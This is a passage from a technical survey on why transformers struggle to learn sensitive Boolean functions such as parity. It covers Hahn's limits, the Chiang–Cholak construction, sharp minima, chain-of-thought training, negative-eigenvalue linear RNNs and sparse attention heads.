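Vasudeva and colleagues lowered transformers' sensitivity further, making them more robust, by penalising changes in their output when noise was added to a patch. But *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when the input bits contain random errors, a bias towards low sensitivity can stop transformers from learning the true function, while LSTMs fail because they overfit.

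*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly whether one bias suits all tasks. The activation function strongly affects how simple a random network is, so Teney and colleagues learned it from data. They replaced the activation function in a transformer's feedforward layers, and in some versions the softmax that computes attention weights, with flexible curves. They adjusted the curves on held-out data while training several networks in parallel, then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. Any improvement in the new networks therefore comes from the curves and not from weights learned earlier.

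The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. Networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster, and results varied less from run to run. But a curve tuned for one task rarely helped with another unless the two were closely related, such as addition with digits in normal and reversed order. Many tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for.

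On language and code, the gains were small but carried over between data sets. In 12-layer models trained on web text, the tuned activation function lowered validation loss from 3.72 to 3.68. Attempts to improve on softmax mostly failed. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers are close to a good design for language but poorly suited to algorithmic tasks.

Teney and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, so it is unclear whether the tuned networks did better because they were less biased towards insensitive functions. This would fit modular addition, where changing either number always changes the answer, but the new curves could also have helped in other ways. The largest model had 162 million parameters, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might vanish with more data.

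## Why transformers can express parity but rarely learn it

Early theory suggested that no transformer could compute parity on long strings. Researchers have since built transformers that can, so training must explain why they rarely learn it.

### Early limits

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied transformers with hard attention, in which each head copies the vector at the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over positions. Hahn's main result is that setting a small fraction of the bits in a long string in the right way, say 10 per cent of them, can make the output depend on only a fixed number of the remaining bits, however long the string is.

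The adversary fixes input bits that attract high attention scores, so the first-layer heads attend to those and ignore most of the rest. Repeating this for each layer leaves only a handful of free bits that can affect the output. Parity depends on every free bit, whatever the values of the others, so a transformer with hard attention cannot compute it on long strings. It can compute AND, because a head can attend to a 0 if there is one, and a single 0 makes the result 0.

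Hahn proved that when a transformer uses ordinary attention, which averages over positions, flipping one of n input bits changes its output by at most order 1/n. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, point out that this limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy. A transformer could still give every odd string a probability just above ½ and every even string one just below it.

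### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak built such a transformer, with two layers and vectors of nine numbers. They place a marker symbol at position 0, where the network produces its answer, and n counts the marker as well as the bits. If k is the number of ones, the network works as follows:

1. Each position i starts with its symbol, the fraction i/n, and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.
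2. The first attention layer gives all positions equal weight. The average contains k/n, the share of ones, and also 1/n.
3. At each position, the feedforward network compares i/n with k/n. It outputs 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else, by computing (max(0, k−i−1) − 2·max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1))/n.
4. The second attention layer has one head that favours odd positions and one that favours even positions. The first head's average minus the second's is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

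The string 10110 has three ones, so the network marks position 3 and detects that 3 is odd. The symbol at position 3 doesn't affect this step, because the network uses positions only to represent the count.

When n is even, the final number is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. For a string of 39 bits, its magnitude is at most 0.00125, which gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5003. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found that it classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, though with almost no confidence.

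Layer norm can fix the confidence problem if ε, the small constant added to the variance, is 0. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that keeps only the final number s and its negative, −s, and layer norm then rescales this pair to a fixed size, no matter how small s is. With a positive ε, as in every implementation they know of, layer norm can't bring a very small s up to that size, so confidence still fades as strings get longer.

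They also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads on parity, but none learned it under any setting they tried. To see why their own solution is hard to find, they changed only the weight that produces k/n. The loss rose and fell so rapidly around the correct value of 1 that gradient descent would struggle to recover from even a small error. The loss changes this quickly because a weight of 1.002, for example, puts the mark for a string with 500 ones at position 501 instead of 500, which flips the answer.

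### How many layers parity needs

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one layer is not enough to compute parity, using a bound on the average sensitivity of one-layer transformers. In such a network, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. If the last bit is fixed, every other bit contributes a term to the weighted average, and that term depends only on the bit and its position. Each number that a head produces is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits.

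The number of these linear functions depends on the width and the number of heads, but not on n. Everything after attention is a fixed calculation, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of bounded degree. By a theorem of Kane (2014), the sign of one such polynomial has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n. A function of a fixed number of these signs has an average sensitivity of at most the same order, which is too low for parity.

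This proof allows weights of any size. The bound is close to the best possible, because one layer can compute majority by averaging the bits and comparing the result with a threshold.

Two layers are enough to express parity, as Chiang and Cholak's network shows. An identity in Hahn and Rofin suggests why the second layer helps so much. A string has an odd number of ones exactly when a majority of its ones have more than half of all the ones at or before their position. With three ones, this holds for the second and third, which are a majority. With four, it holds only for the third and fourth, which are not. Parity is therefore a majority of majorities. Each majority has an average sensitivity of order √n, and multiplying the two gives order n, which matches the sensitivity of parity. Transformers easily learn majority and comparisons of position, so parity shows that a function can be hard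 to learn even when its parts are easy.

Earlier constructions relied on assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Chiang and Cholak's position encodings include i/n, where i is the position and n is the length of the string. In language models that process text from left to right, the length is not available at most positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this and other assumptions by using two more layers. Their four-layer transformer uses ordinary soft attention, has no layer norm, and works with or without left-to-right masking.

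Its strategy is again to find position k and check whether k is even or odd. The first attention step encodes the count k as a number between 5 and 10. The next produces a more precise encoding by using that number to set how steeply attention rises along the string. A further step gives position k the highest attention score by a margin of order n⁶, so nearly all the weight falls there. This works only if ones make up a small share of the string, so the network first splits the string into a fixed number of interleaved parts, computes their parities in parallel and combines them.

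Hahn's 1/n limit does not rule out this construction because the numbers that encode positions grow with the string's length. Some are of order n¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶ for a 40-bit string. The construction proves that transformers can express parity without layer norm, but it is not a reason to expect training to produce such weights.

### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin look at what happens near a set of weights that does compute a sensitive function. They add a random change Δ of size ρ to the weights θ and measure how far the output T moves:

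sharpness(ρ, n) = E[ (T with weights θ + Δ − T with weights θ)² ]

E averages over all n-bit strings and all directions of Δ. The weights here exclude the vectors that encode positions. If the original network fits its target perfectly, the sharpness equals the rise in mean squared error.

Their theorem concerns a transformer with L layers and vectors of d numbers, under these assumptions:

- d is greater than 12L. Typical models meet this easily: LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the theorem requires a width above 384.
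- All outputs lie between −1 and 1.
- Layer norm appears at least once, with ε at 0 or above.
- The weights stay fixed as n grows, or at least a constant C that summarises their size stays bounded. C also covers the size of the position vectors.

The conclusion is:

lim(ρ→0) lim inf(n→∞) sharpness(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf(n→∞) as(T)/(2n) − L·exp(−Ω(d))

The last term shrinks exponentially with width, and the 2 disappears if the outputs are always +1 or −1. ("Lim inf" is the lowest level to which a quantity keeps returning as n grows.) For parity, as(T)/n is 1, so the sharpness of a wide network is at least about 1. A tiny random change to the weights therefore leaves the network no better on long strings than one that outputs 0 for every string, which has a mean squared error of 1.

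For majority and for sparse functions such as copying the first bit, as(T)/n shrinks towards 0, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Low sensitivity allows these functions to have flat minima, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

### Why sensitive weights are fragile

Layer norm subtracts the mean before rescaling, so with ε at 0 it turns the vector (5.001, 4.999) into (1, −1). If flipping an input bit changes the vector to (4.999, 5.001), the result becomes (−1, 1), so a change of 0.002 in each coordinate reverses the result.

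If a small change in a bias adds 0.01 to the first number, the two vectors become (5.011, 4.999) and (5.009, 5.001). Layer norm turns both into (1, −1), so the input bit no longer has any effect. Weights that let the network respond to such a small difference in its input also make it sensitive to small changes in the weights themselves.

The proof extends this idea to whole transformers:

1. To compute parity, the network must reverse its output whenever any one of the n bits flips.
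2. Attention dilutes each flip. For almost all strings, the effects of all n flips on a vector in the first layer, before layer norm, add up to an amount of order log n at most.
3. The network must therefore amplify these effects, through large weights or through layer norm.
4. A random change to the bias just before layer norm almost always removes strong amplification, for the same reason as in Kövér and colleagues' proof.
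5. The changed network has an average sensitivity of at most about n^(1/2 + 6L/d), apart from rare exceptions. This grows more slowly than n when d is greater than 12L, which is where that assumption comes from.
6. A function with such low sensitivity cannot resemble parity. If c is its Fourier coefficient for full parity, then n·c² is at most its average sensitivity, so c shrinks towards 0. Its mean squared difference from parity is at least (1 − c)², which approaches 1.

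The need for amplification can be written as an inequality. Let the blowup be the product, over all layers, of one plus the largest factor by which layer norm scales any vector in that layer. For a network with H attention heads per layer that computes f:

C · E[blowup²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more blowup. It does not grow for majority, although a related bound still requires a blowup of order n^(1/4) around strings with almost equal numbers of ones and zeros. Such strings are too rare to raise the average.

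Hahn and Rofin describe transformers that compute sensitive functions as isolated in parameter space. Their theorem averages over random directions, nearly all of which lead away from parity. Some changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged, such as doubling the weights into a ReLU unit in a feedforward layer and halving the weights out of it.

The inequality also helps explain why copying the first bit is easier than parity, which Kövér and colleagues' theorem on random weights could not explain. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10 to recognise the first bit, accuracy on strings of length 1,000 was hardly better than chance. Multiplying the attention scores by log n solved the problem, because the first position then keeps a substantial share of the attention at any length. Scaling the first layer's scores does not affect C, so Hahn and Rofin's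 bound allows this fix for the first bit but still applies in full to parity.

### Measuring sharpness

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers with a width of 128 to compute four functions on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. They discarded networks with a final mean squared error above 0.001 to study only networks that had learned the function. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed.

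| Function | Average sensitivity | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | order √n | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

Sharpness rose about 28 times as fast for parity as for majority. At about 30 bits, parity's sharpness was already close to the theoretical limit of 1. In separate tests on much longer strings, sharpness increased for majority but showed little trend for the first bit and the mean. Hahn and Rofin could not train a comparable network on parity at those lengths. The networks in those tests also had a width of only 4, which does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

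To study the trade-off between weight size and layer norm blowup, they varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights, from 0 to 0.4. Networks with smaller weights had more blowup for every function. At 5 bits, parity showed a similar trade-off to the other functions. At 10, 15 and 20 bits, parity required larger weights than the other functions for the same blowup, or more blowup for the same weights. Input length made little visible difference for the other functions.

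Hahn and Rofin also linked sharpness to how transformers label strings they weren't trained on. They labelled all 1,024 strings of 10 bits at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The labels these transformers gave the whole set were less sensitive than the original labels, especially when the training set was small. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on each complete set of labels, and those that fitted the less sensitive labels had flatter minima.

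This agrees with another consequence of the theorem, which also holds on average when sharpness is measured only on a random training set. A flat minimum therefore limits sensitivity on unseen strings, even if no two training strings differ by a single flip. The experiment shows that the functions transformers learn have flatter minima, but not that transformers learn them because of the flatness.

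### Where minima lie and how training reaches them

The theorem describes the loss near a solution, but training usually starts far from one. A steep minimum can still be easy to reach if the loss slopes towards it from a distance. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that they prove nothing about how training proceeds.

In their training curves for 25-bit inputs, averaged over the 39 runs that learned parity, sharpness jumped as the loss fell to zero. Blowup also rose briefly, and later grew to compensate as weight decay shrank the weights. Even after 100,000 steps, sharpness stayed well above the level that less sensitive functions reach quickly. Training can therefore enter a steep minimum, so steepness alone does not make parity unlearnable.

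*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that training can fail without getting trapped in a bad minimum, though its result does not cover transformers. It studies tree tensor networks, which combine the input bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For parity, no bad local minimum of the smallest possible norm obstructs learning. From a particular half-learned state, there is a path that lowers the loss, but its order is at least n/2, where n is the number of input bits. If order has its usual meaning here, moving a small distance t along the path lowers the loss by no more than about t^(n/2). With 40 bits and t = 0.1, this is 10⁻²⁰, far too little for gradient descent to follow in practice.

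The theorem also does not fully explain the contrast with LSTMs, which do learn full parity. Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers need steep minima for parity, but they do not prove that LSTMs can avoid them. Their proof covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other. They leave open whether the left-to-right masking used in most language models changes the result.

The theorem also applies only when layer norm's ε is 0. With a positive ε and fixed weights, another of Hahn and Rofin's bounds limits sensitivity to order log n for almost every string. No such transformer can compute parity at all lengths, so the theorem places no constraint on its minima. With the ε of 0.00001 that Chiang and Cholak used in training, each layer norm can amplify a difference by a factor of up to about 316. That may be enough for a real network to rely on the same fragile mechanism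 for short strings.

The theorem also doesn't cover the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, because it has no layer norm and its position vectors grow without limit. This construction is probably fragile too, because it relies on a margin of order n⁶ between scores built from numbers of order n¹⁰. Still, Hahn and Rofin claim more than they prove when they call fragility unavoidable for any transformer that computes a highly sensitive function.

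### Why short strings escape

The order of the theorem's two limits matters. The theorem first fixes the size of the weight change and lets the strings grow, and only then lets the change shrink. Any change, however small, can ruin the network if the strings are long enough. But at a fixed length, a small enough change does no harm, just as with copying the first bit.

The theorem may take effect only at extremely large lengths. C contains the exponential of 4d times the norms of the attention matrices above the first layer. For two layers and a width of 128, even a norm of 0.1 makes this factor more than 10²². The inequality would then not require any blowup until n exceeded 10⁴⁴, so the theorem cannot explain failures to learn parity on short strings. The experiments show a clear pattern by 10 bits, so they support the proposed mechanism much better than they support the numerical bound.

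*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on such extreme lengths. It builds on evidence that transformers can compute parity by storing the odd-even pattern in a feedforward layer. The paper argues that higher-degree functions require larger weights and a more strongly curved feedforward function, which should also make the loss more curved.

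For parity, the feedforward layer would have to turn the share of 1s in an n-bit input into an answer that alternates between −1 and +1. Each additional 1 changes the share by 1/n, so the layer needs an average slope of 2n between neighbouring counts. The slope is 10 at 5 bits and 80 at 40 bits. For majority, the answer changes only once, near a share of ½.

The same fragility affects length generalisation, the ability to answer correctly on strings longer than any in training. Weights that differ slightly from an ideal solution can work perfectly at the training length and fail on longer strings. According to Hahn and Rofin, a transformer would have to match such a solution exactly to compute parity at every length, unless it can write out intermediate steps.

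## How intermediate steps and recurrence make parity easy

A transformer doesn't have to compute parity in a single pass. If it can write intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought, or scratchpad), it can go through the string 1011 from left to right and write the parity of the bits so far: 1, 1, 0, 1. The last number is the answer. Each one depends only on the previous answer and one new bit:

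| Step | Previous answer | New bit | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a single pass, the answer has sensitivity 4. In the chain, each step has sensitivity 2, because the answers already written count as inputs. Flipping the first bit of the string without changing the first three answers leaves the correct fourth answer the same. A 40-bit string needs 40 steps, but each still has sensitivity 2. Similarly, Hahn and Rofin prove that for every task a machine with a fixed number of states can do, the sensitivity of each step does not grow with the length of the input.

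They also trained a small transformer to write running parities and measured its sharpness, which stayed low even at about 300 bits and showed no clear rise with length. In their single-pass networks, sharpness had come close to the theoretical limit by about 30 bits. The two kinds of network differed in size and design, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but the lack of a trend over hundreds of bits is good evidence that the intermediate steps remove the problem.

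A single wrong answer in the chain still reverses all the later ones. If each of 300 steps were right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors were independent, the final answer would be right only about 77 per cent of the time.

### Learning from worked steps

Low sensitivity removes an obstacle to learning each step, but it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Two theoretical papers prove that training does succeed for simplified transformers on sparse parity, the parity of k hidden positions out of n.

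*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses chains that add one hidden bit at a time, always in the same order. Without the chain, no single bit is correlated with the answer when there are at least two hidden bits, so gradient descent gets little signal about which bits matter. With the chain, each answer equals the new hidden bit if the previous answer is 0, and the opposite of that bit if the previous answer is 1. Given the previous answer, only the new bit is correlated with the next one. Training can therefore find the right position from simple correlations, and attention then concentrates on it.

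Their theorems concern a one-layer transformer without layer norm, whose token vectors stay fixed at random values. With the chain, it learns the task perfectly in a constant number of training steps, from a number of examples roughly proportional to n. Without the chain, it needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than chance, even though some setting of its weights computes the answer. This lower bound assumes that training passes over the data a fixed number of times and uses too little memory to store the information needed to identify the hidden positions.

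The theorems require k to lie between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With natural logarithms, that range contains no k above 1 until n reaches the tens of thousands, so the evidence for shorter strings comes from experiments. On 100-bit strings, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned the task from chains for every k tested from 20 to 100, where k = 100 is full parity. Without chains, training exceeded its budget of examples once k reached 4.

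Transformers can learn parity without chains when training repeats the same examples many times. On 20-bit strings with 6 hidden positions, most of the transformers that Wen and colleagues trained did so from only 10,000 examples, given up to 1,000 passes over them. With chains, 5 passes were enough. More data can also hurt, since one of their larger networks learned without chains from 50,000 examples but failed with a million. The exponential bound therefore describes training on mostly fresh data.

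*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) arranges the steps as a tree. With 8 hidden bits, the network computes the parities of four pairs, then combines these into two results, then one. Kim and Suzuki fix the feedforward function by hand so that it turns the average of two bits, written as ±1, into their product. An average of 0 gives −1, and an average of 1 or −1 gives 1. The network has to learn only which two earlier tokens to attend to at each step.

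They prove that a single gradient update can teach it this, given somewhat more than n² examples, a carefully chosen large learning rate and teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct earlier steps during training. The update works as follows:

1. Attention starts out uniform, so every pair of earlier tokens contributes to the gradient.
2. The contributions include the product of the correct result and the two tokens in the pair, added up over all examples.
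3. For the right pair, this product is always 1. With 10,000 examples, the sum is 10,000.
4. For a wrong pair, the product is 1 or −1 about equally often, so the sum is typically around 100 in size.
5. One large update therefore raises the attention on the right pair far more than on any other token.

Without teacher forcing, an early mistake spoils the later steps. To prevent this, Kim and Suzuki also run the network on random strings and set later outputs to zero until the previous level of the tree gives useful results. With this filter and weights rounded to whole numbers, the network learns one level per update and needs log₂ k updates in all.

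The experiments used 64-bit strings and more ordinary learning rates. With 32 hidden positions, a network trained only on final answers did no better than one that always outputs 0. Training on the intermediate steps without teacher forcing or the filter reduced errors in those steps but never produced useful final answers. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter solved the task.

The contrast with training on final answers alone is harder to prove. Kim and Suzuki's negative result assumes that k grows in proportion to n and that the gradients contain small worst-case errors. With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough, but with polynomially many examples, the proven gap is only between one update and a small power of n updates. About n examples contain enough information to find the hidden positions, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for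 solving linear equations, can find them by comparing the examples with one another.

These negative results depend on the network having to search for hidden positions. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that full parity needs no search. Its difficulty therefore needs another explanation, such as sensitivity. Both papers also give the network correct intermediate steps during training, so neither shows that a transformer would discover useful steps by itself.

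### How short a chain can be

Writing one step per bit is slow, but a shorter chain makes some steps more sensitive. Flipping one input bit changes the final answer, so some token in the chain must be the first to change. The tokens before it are unchanged, so that step must respond directly to the flipped bit. This holds for each of the n bits, so a chain of m steps must contain a step that responds directly to at least n/m of them. For example, a 10-step chain for 40 bits has at least one step that responds directly to 4 or more input bits.

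Amiri and colleagues tested shorter chains on strings of up to 500 bits by leaving out some of the running answers. Transformers still succeeded when the chain kept about every third answer, but failed when it kept far fewer. When the chain keeps every third answer, each step computes the parity of four bits (three new bits and the previous answer), so its sensitivity is 4.

This simple argument would still allow √n steps that each respond to √n bits, and transformers do learn majority, whose average sensitivity is of that order. For hard attention, where each head reads exactly one position, Amiri and colleagues prove that the number of steps must grow in proportion to n. The running-parity chain is therefore as short as possible, up to a constant factor. The proof extends Hahn's argument about single-pass transformers:

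1. An adversary fixes some of the input bits so that every vector the network computes from the input depends on at most c of the free bits. The number c doesn't grow with n.
2. For each written token, every head in every layer reads one position. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing at most c·H·L more bits settles what the token is.
3. For a chain of m tokens, fixing c·H·L·m more bits therefore settles the whole chain, including the answer.
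4. If m grows more slowly than n, many bits are still free when the answer is settled. This is impossible for parity, where any free bit can change the answer.

A hard-attention transformer can compute AND with no written steps, even though every bit can matter and each head reads only one. Those two facts alone therefore don't show that a task needs steps. For yes-or-no tasks that a finite-state machine can do, Amiri and colleagues show that a hard-attention transformer needs either no steps or a number proportional to the input length. They also prove that computing the middle digit of a product or the median of a list takes at least linearly many steps.

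The content of the steps matters as well as their number. If the chain consists only of dots, the number of dots a hard-attention transformer needs to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial in n. In experiments with ordinary transformers, dots helped much less than running answers, even when there were far more dots than bits.

These bounds do not carry over directly to ordinary attention. Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity without writing any intermediate steps, though training did not produce it. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary transformer could learn a chain much shorter than the input.

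### Two states and a minus sign

A recurrent network can do the calculation in the first table without writing out the intermediate steps, by keeping the previous answer in its internal state. It then acts as a two-state machine in which a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The same weights perform every update, however long the string is.

Recurrence alone is not enough, however. Linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, multiply the old state by something that depends on the new symbol and then add something. This makes them easier than LSTMs to run in parallel, but their standard versions cannot compute parity on strings of every length. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, explain why with a state h that is a single number:

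hₜ = a(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

Set h₀ = 0, a(0) = 1, b(0) = 0, a(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1. A 0 then leaves h unchanged, and a 1 replaces h with 1 − h. For the input 1011, h starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 1, which are again the running parities.

The calculation relies on the multiplier −1, but the standard versions keep the multiplier between 0 and 1. On a string of ones, with a(1) = ½ and b(1) = 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. It only increases, and with finite precision it eventually stops changing, while parity keeps alternating. With a(1) = 1, the state counts the ones, but the count outgrows any fixed precision, and something else still has to work out whether it is odd.

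In larger models the multiplier is a matrix, and its eigenvalues take the place of a(1). Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales certain directions. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can compute parity at every length only if some layer's matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Sarrof and colleagues (2024) had already shown this for diagonal matrices, which update each number in the state separately.

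The remedy is to allow negative eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues trained diagonal networks on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256. Networks with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 did no better than chance, while those with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 were always right. On ordinary language modelling, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters performed about as well with the wider range as with the original one, so the restriction seems to have brought little benefit there.

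### How much data each kind of network needs

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples transformers and recurrent networks need to learn parity and other running sums. They compared three kinds of training data. For the string 1011, the network sees one of the following:

- **Final answer:** only the answer 1, after the whole string.
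- **Chain:** the answers 1, 1, 0, 1, written one after another when the string is finished.
- **Aligned answers:** the same four answers, each given at the position of the bit it includes.

The table shows the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned parity almost perfectly. The training strings had random lengths from 2 bits up to the maximum, and the test strings had the same range. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one.

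| Network | Training data | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
| Transformer | Chain | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| Transformer | Aligned answers | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| LSTM | Final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM | Chain | 45 | 692 | 13,400 |
| LSTM | Aligned answers | 4 | 4 | 2 |

There are 2,044 strings of 2 to 10 bits. To learn from final answers, the transformer needed more than a quarter of them and the LSTM needed about 1 per cent. With aligned answers, two strings were enough for the LSTM at the longest setting, because each string can show up to 20 updates and there are only four different updates to learn.

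Sensitivity helps explain why longer chains work better for transformers than aligned answers. A transformer that gives aligned answers computes each one from the string, without reading its earlier answers, so the answer at position 20 still has sensitivity 20. For sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed 1,700 examples with chains and 2 million with aligned answers. But sensitivity doesn't explain why aligned answers work better than final answers alone, since the last answer is equally sensitive in both cases. The answers for short prefixes probably help because they give the network easier functions to learn first.

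The order is reversed for LSTMs, which do better with aligned answers than with a chain that starts after the string has ended. Such a chain forces the LSTM to store every bit in a fixed-size state, while aligned answers match the state updates it already makes as it reads. With aligned answers, the LSTM also outperforms the transformer on tasks that require tracking more states. For sums modulo 15 of up to 20 numbers, the LSTM needed 567 examples, while the transformer did not learn the task.

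"Not learned" may overstate the failure, though. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried the largest training set first and stopped there if the model failed to learn from it. For parity up to 20 bits, that set held nearly all of the roughly 2 million possible strings, and the limit on training allowed only about eight passes over them. Wen and colleagues trained a transformer that learned from 50,000 examples but not from a million, so a smaller set, repeated more often, might have worked.

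When every string had exactly 30 bits, the transformer learned the chain from just 20 examples, far fewer than it needed for mixed lengths up to 20. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this further with sums modulo 5 of 2 to 10 numbers. They trained nine separate transformers, one for each length, and divided the total number of examples these needed by the number a single transformer needed for all the lengths together. With chains, the ratio was 0.28, so the single transformer needed over three times as much data as the nine separate ones combined. For recurrent networks, the ratio was well above 1 with final or aligned answers, because what they learned at one length helped at the others.

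Transformers trained on chains also did no better than chance on parity strings twice as long as any they had trained on, while LSTMs trained on aligned answers were always right. Low sensitivity at each step therefore does not guarantee length generalisation. To write the next running answer, a transformer must also find the right bit in the string, and it may learn to do so separately for each length. These transformers followed GPT-2's design, which learns a separate vector for each position, so vectors for positions beyond the training range would have been untrained.

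## Learning functions that depend on a few positions

When all strings have the same length, the bits that decide the answer can be at the same positions in every string. An attention head can then learn to select those positions and ignore the rest, and the feedforward layer after it computes a variable from the bits found there. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) calls this sparse variable creation. A sparse variable is a number inside the network that depends on only a few input positions.

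### How one head selects four bits

Edelman and colleagues construct weights that do this. For the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 40, the network works as follows:

1. Every position has a fixed vector, and the 40 vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The head compares each position's vector with the sum of the four relevant ones. The relevant positions get an attention score of R, and the others get about 0.
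2. With R = 6.5, the four relevant positions together receive 98.7 per cent of the attention.
3. Each position contributes +1 if its bit is 0 and −1 if its bit is 1. The head's output is therefore close to 1, ½, 0, −½ or −1, depending on whether the four bits include zero, one, two, three or four ones.
4. The feedforward layer turns values near 1, 0 and −1 into "even" and values near ½ and −½ into "odd".

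The other 36 positions shift the average by less than 0.03, too little to confuse values that are ½ apart. The score needed grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so R only has to rise to about 8.8 for strings of 400 bits.

The same head also works for the AND or the majority of the four bits, since these depend only on how many of the bits are ones. If the bits play different roles, the construction uses one head for each relevant bit. The feedforward layer then stores an answer for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of the k relevant bits, so its size grows exponentially with k.

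*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer without a feedforward layer needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits. In its construction, each head contributes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are linear in the number of ones. A sum of k such fractions can change sign k times as the number of ones rises from 0 to k, and computing parity requires all k changes.

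### Why few examples can be enough

A transformer that can compute a rule may still need many examples to learn it. Edelman and colleagues bound this number by measuring how many substantially different functions a head can compute if its weights stay below a certain size. They use a cover, which is a finite list of functions. For every function the head can compute, some function on the list must be within ε of it on all m training strings. The shorter the list, the fewer examples are needed for good results on the training strings to imply good results on new ones.

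One might expect the list to become much longer as the strings do, because attention involves every position. It does not, for these reasons:

1. If the scores of two heads differ by at most δ at every position, their attention weights differ by at most 2δ in total. This holds for any number of positions, because the weights always add up to one.
2. The error in the head's output therefore depends on the largest error in any one score. Errors do not add up over the n positions.
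3. Each score is a linear function of one position's vector, and so is the value that the position contributes. The training strings contain mn such vectors.
4. To approximate every linear function of limited size on N vectors, a list is long enough if its logarithm grows in proportion to log N. Here N is mn.

Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, the result is:

log(length of the list) ≤ C · log(mn)/ε²

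C depends on the width of the vectors and the limits on the weights. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the right-hand side, which grows by a fixed amount each time the length of the strings doubles.

The bound is smaller for sparse functions because they allow a larger ε. If 4 bits are relevant, flipping one of them moves the head's average by ½, so the same ε works at any length. If all n bits are relevant, flipping one moves an equally weighted average by 2/n. Computing full parity this way therefore requires ε to shrink as 1/n, which makes the bound grow faster than n².

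Even for sparse functions, the total grows as a power of log n rather than in proportion to log n, because the scores in the construction increase with log n and so raise C. The argument also assumes fixed position vectors. Edelman and colleagues warn that if training can change these vectors freely, the logarithm of the list's length could grow in proportion to n.

### Counting examples in practice

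Edelman and colleagues tested the prediction with the AND of 3 hidden bits. The strings had between 100 and 800 bits, and the training sets had between 50 and 200 strings. For each combination, they trained 50 one-layer transformers and counted a run as a success if its accuracy on 10,000 other strings ever exceeded 99 per cent. Always answering 0 gives 87.5 per cent. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, but only some found the rule. At 400 bits, for example, one run with 100 training strings overfitted and one with 200 succeeded.

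The number of examples at which half the runs succeeded grew more slowly than the length of the strings, as one would hope given how much information is needed to identify the relevant positions. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100 and about 85 million ways to choose 3 out of 800. Identifying the right choice therefore takes 17.3 bits for strings of length 100 and 26.3 bits for strings of length 800, which is about 50% more information for a string eight times as long.

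The results don't show whether the growth was logarithmic or just slower than linear, because training succeeded or failed erratically with so few examples. The networks also learned their position vectors, a case where the theory doesn't rule out linear growth, so the result is better than the theorem guarantees.

### The cost of finding the positions

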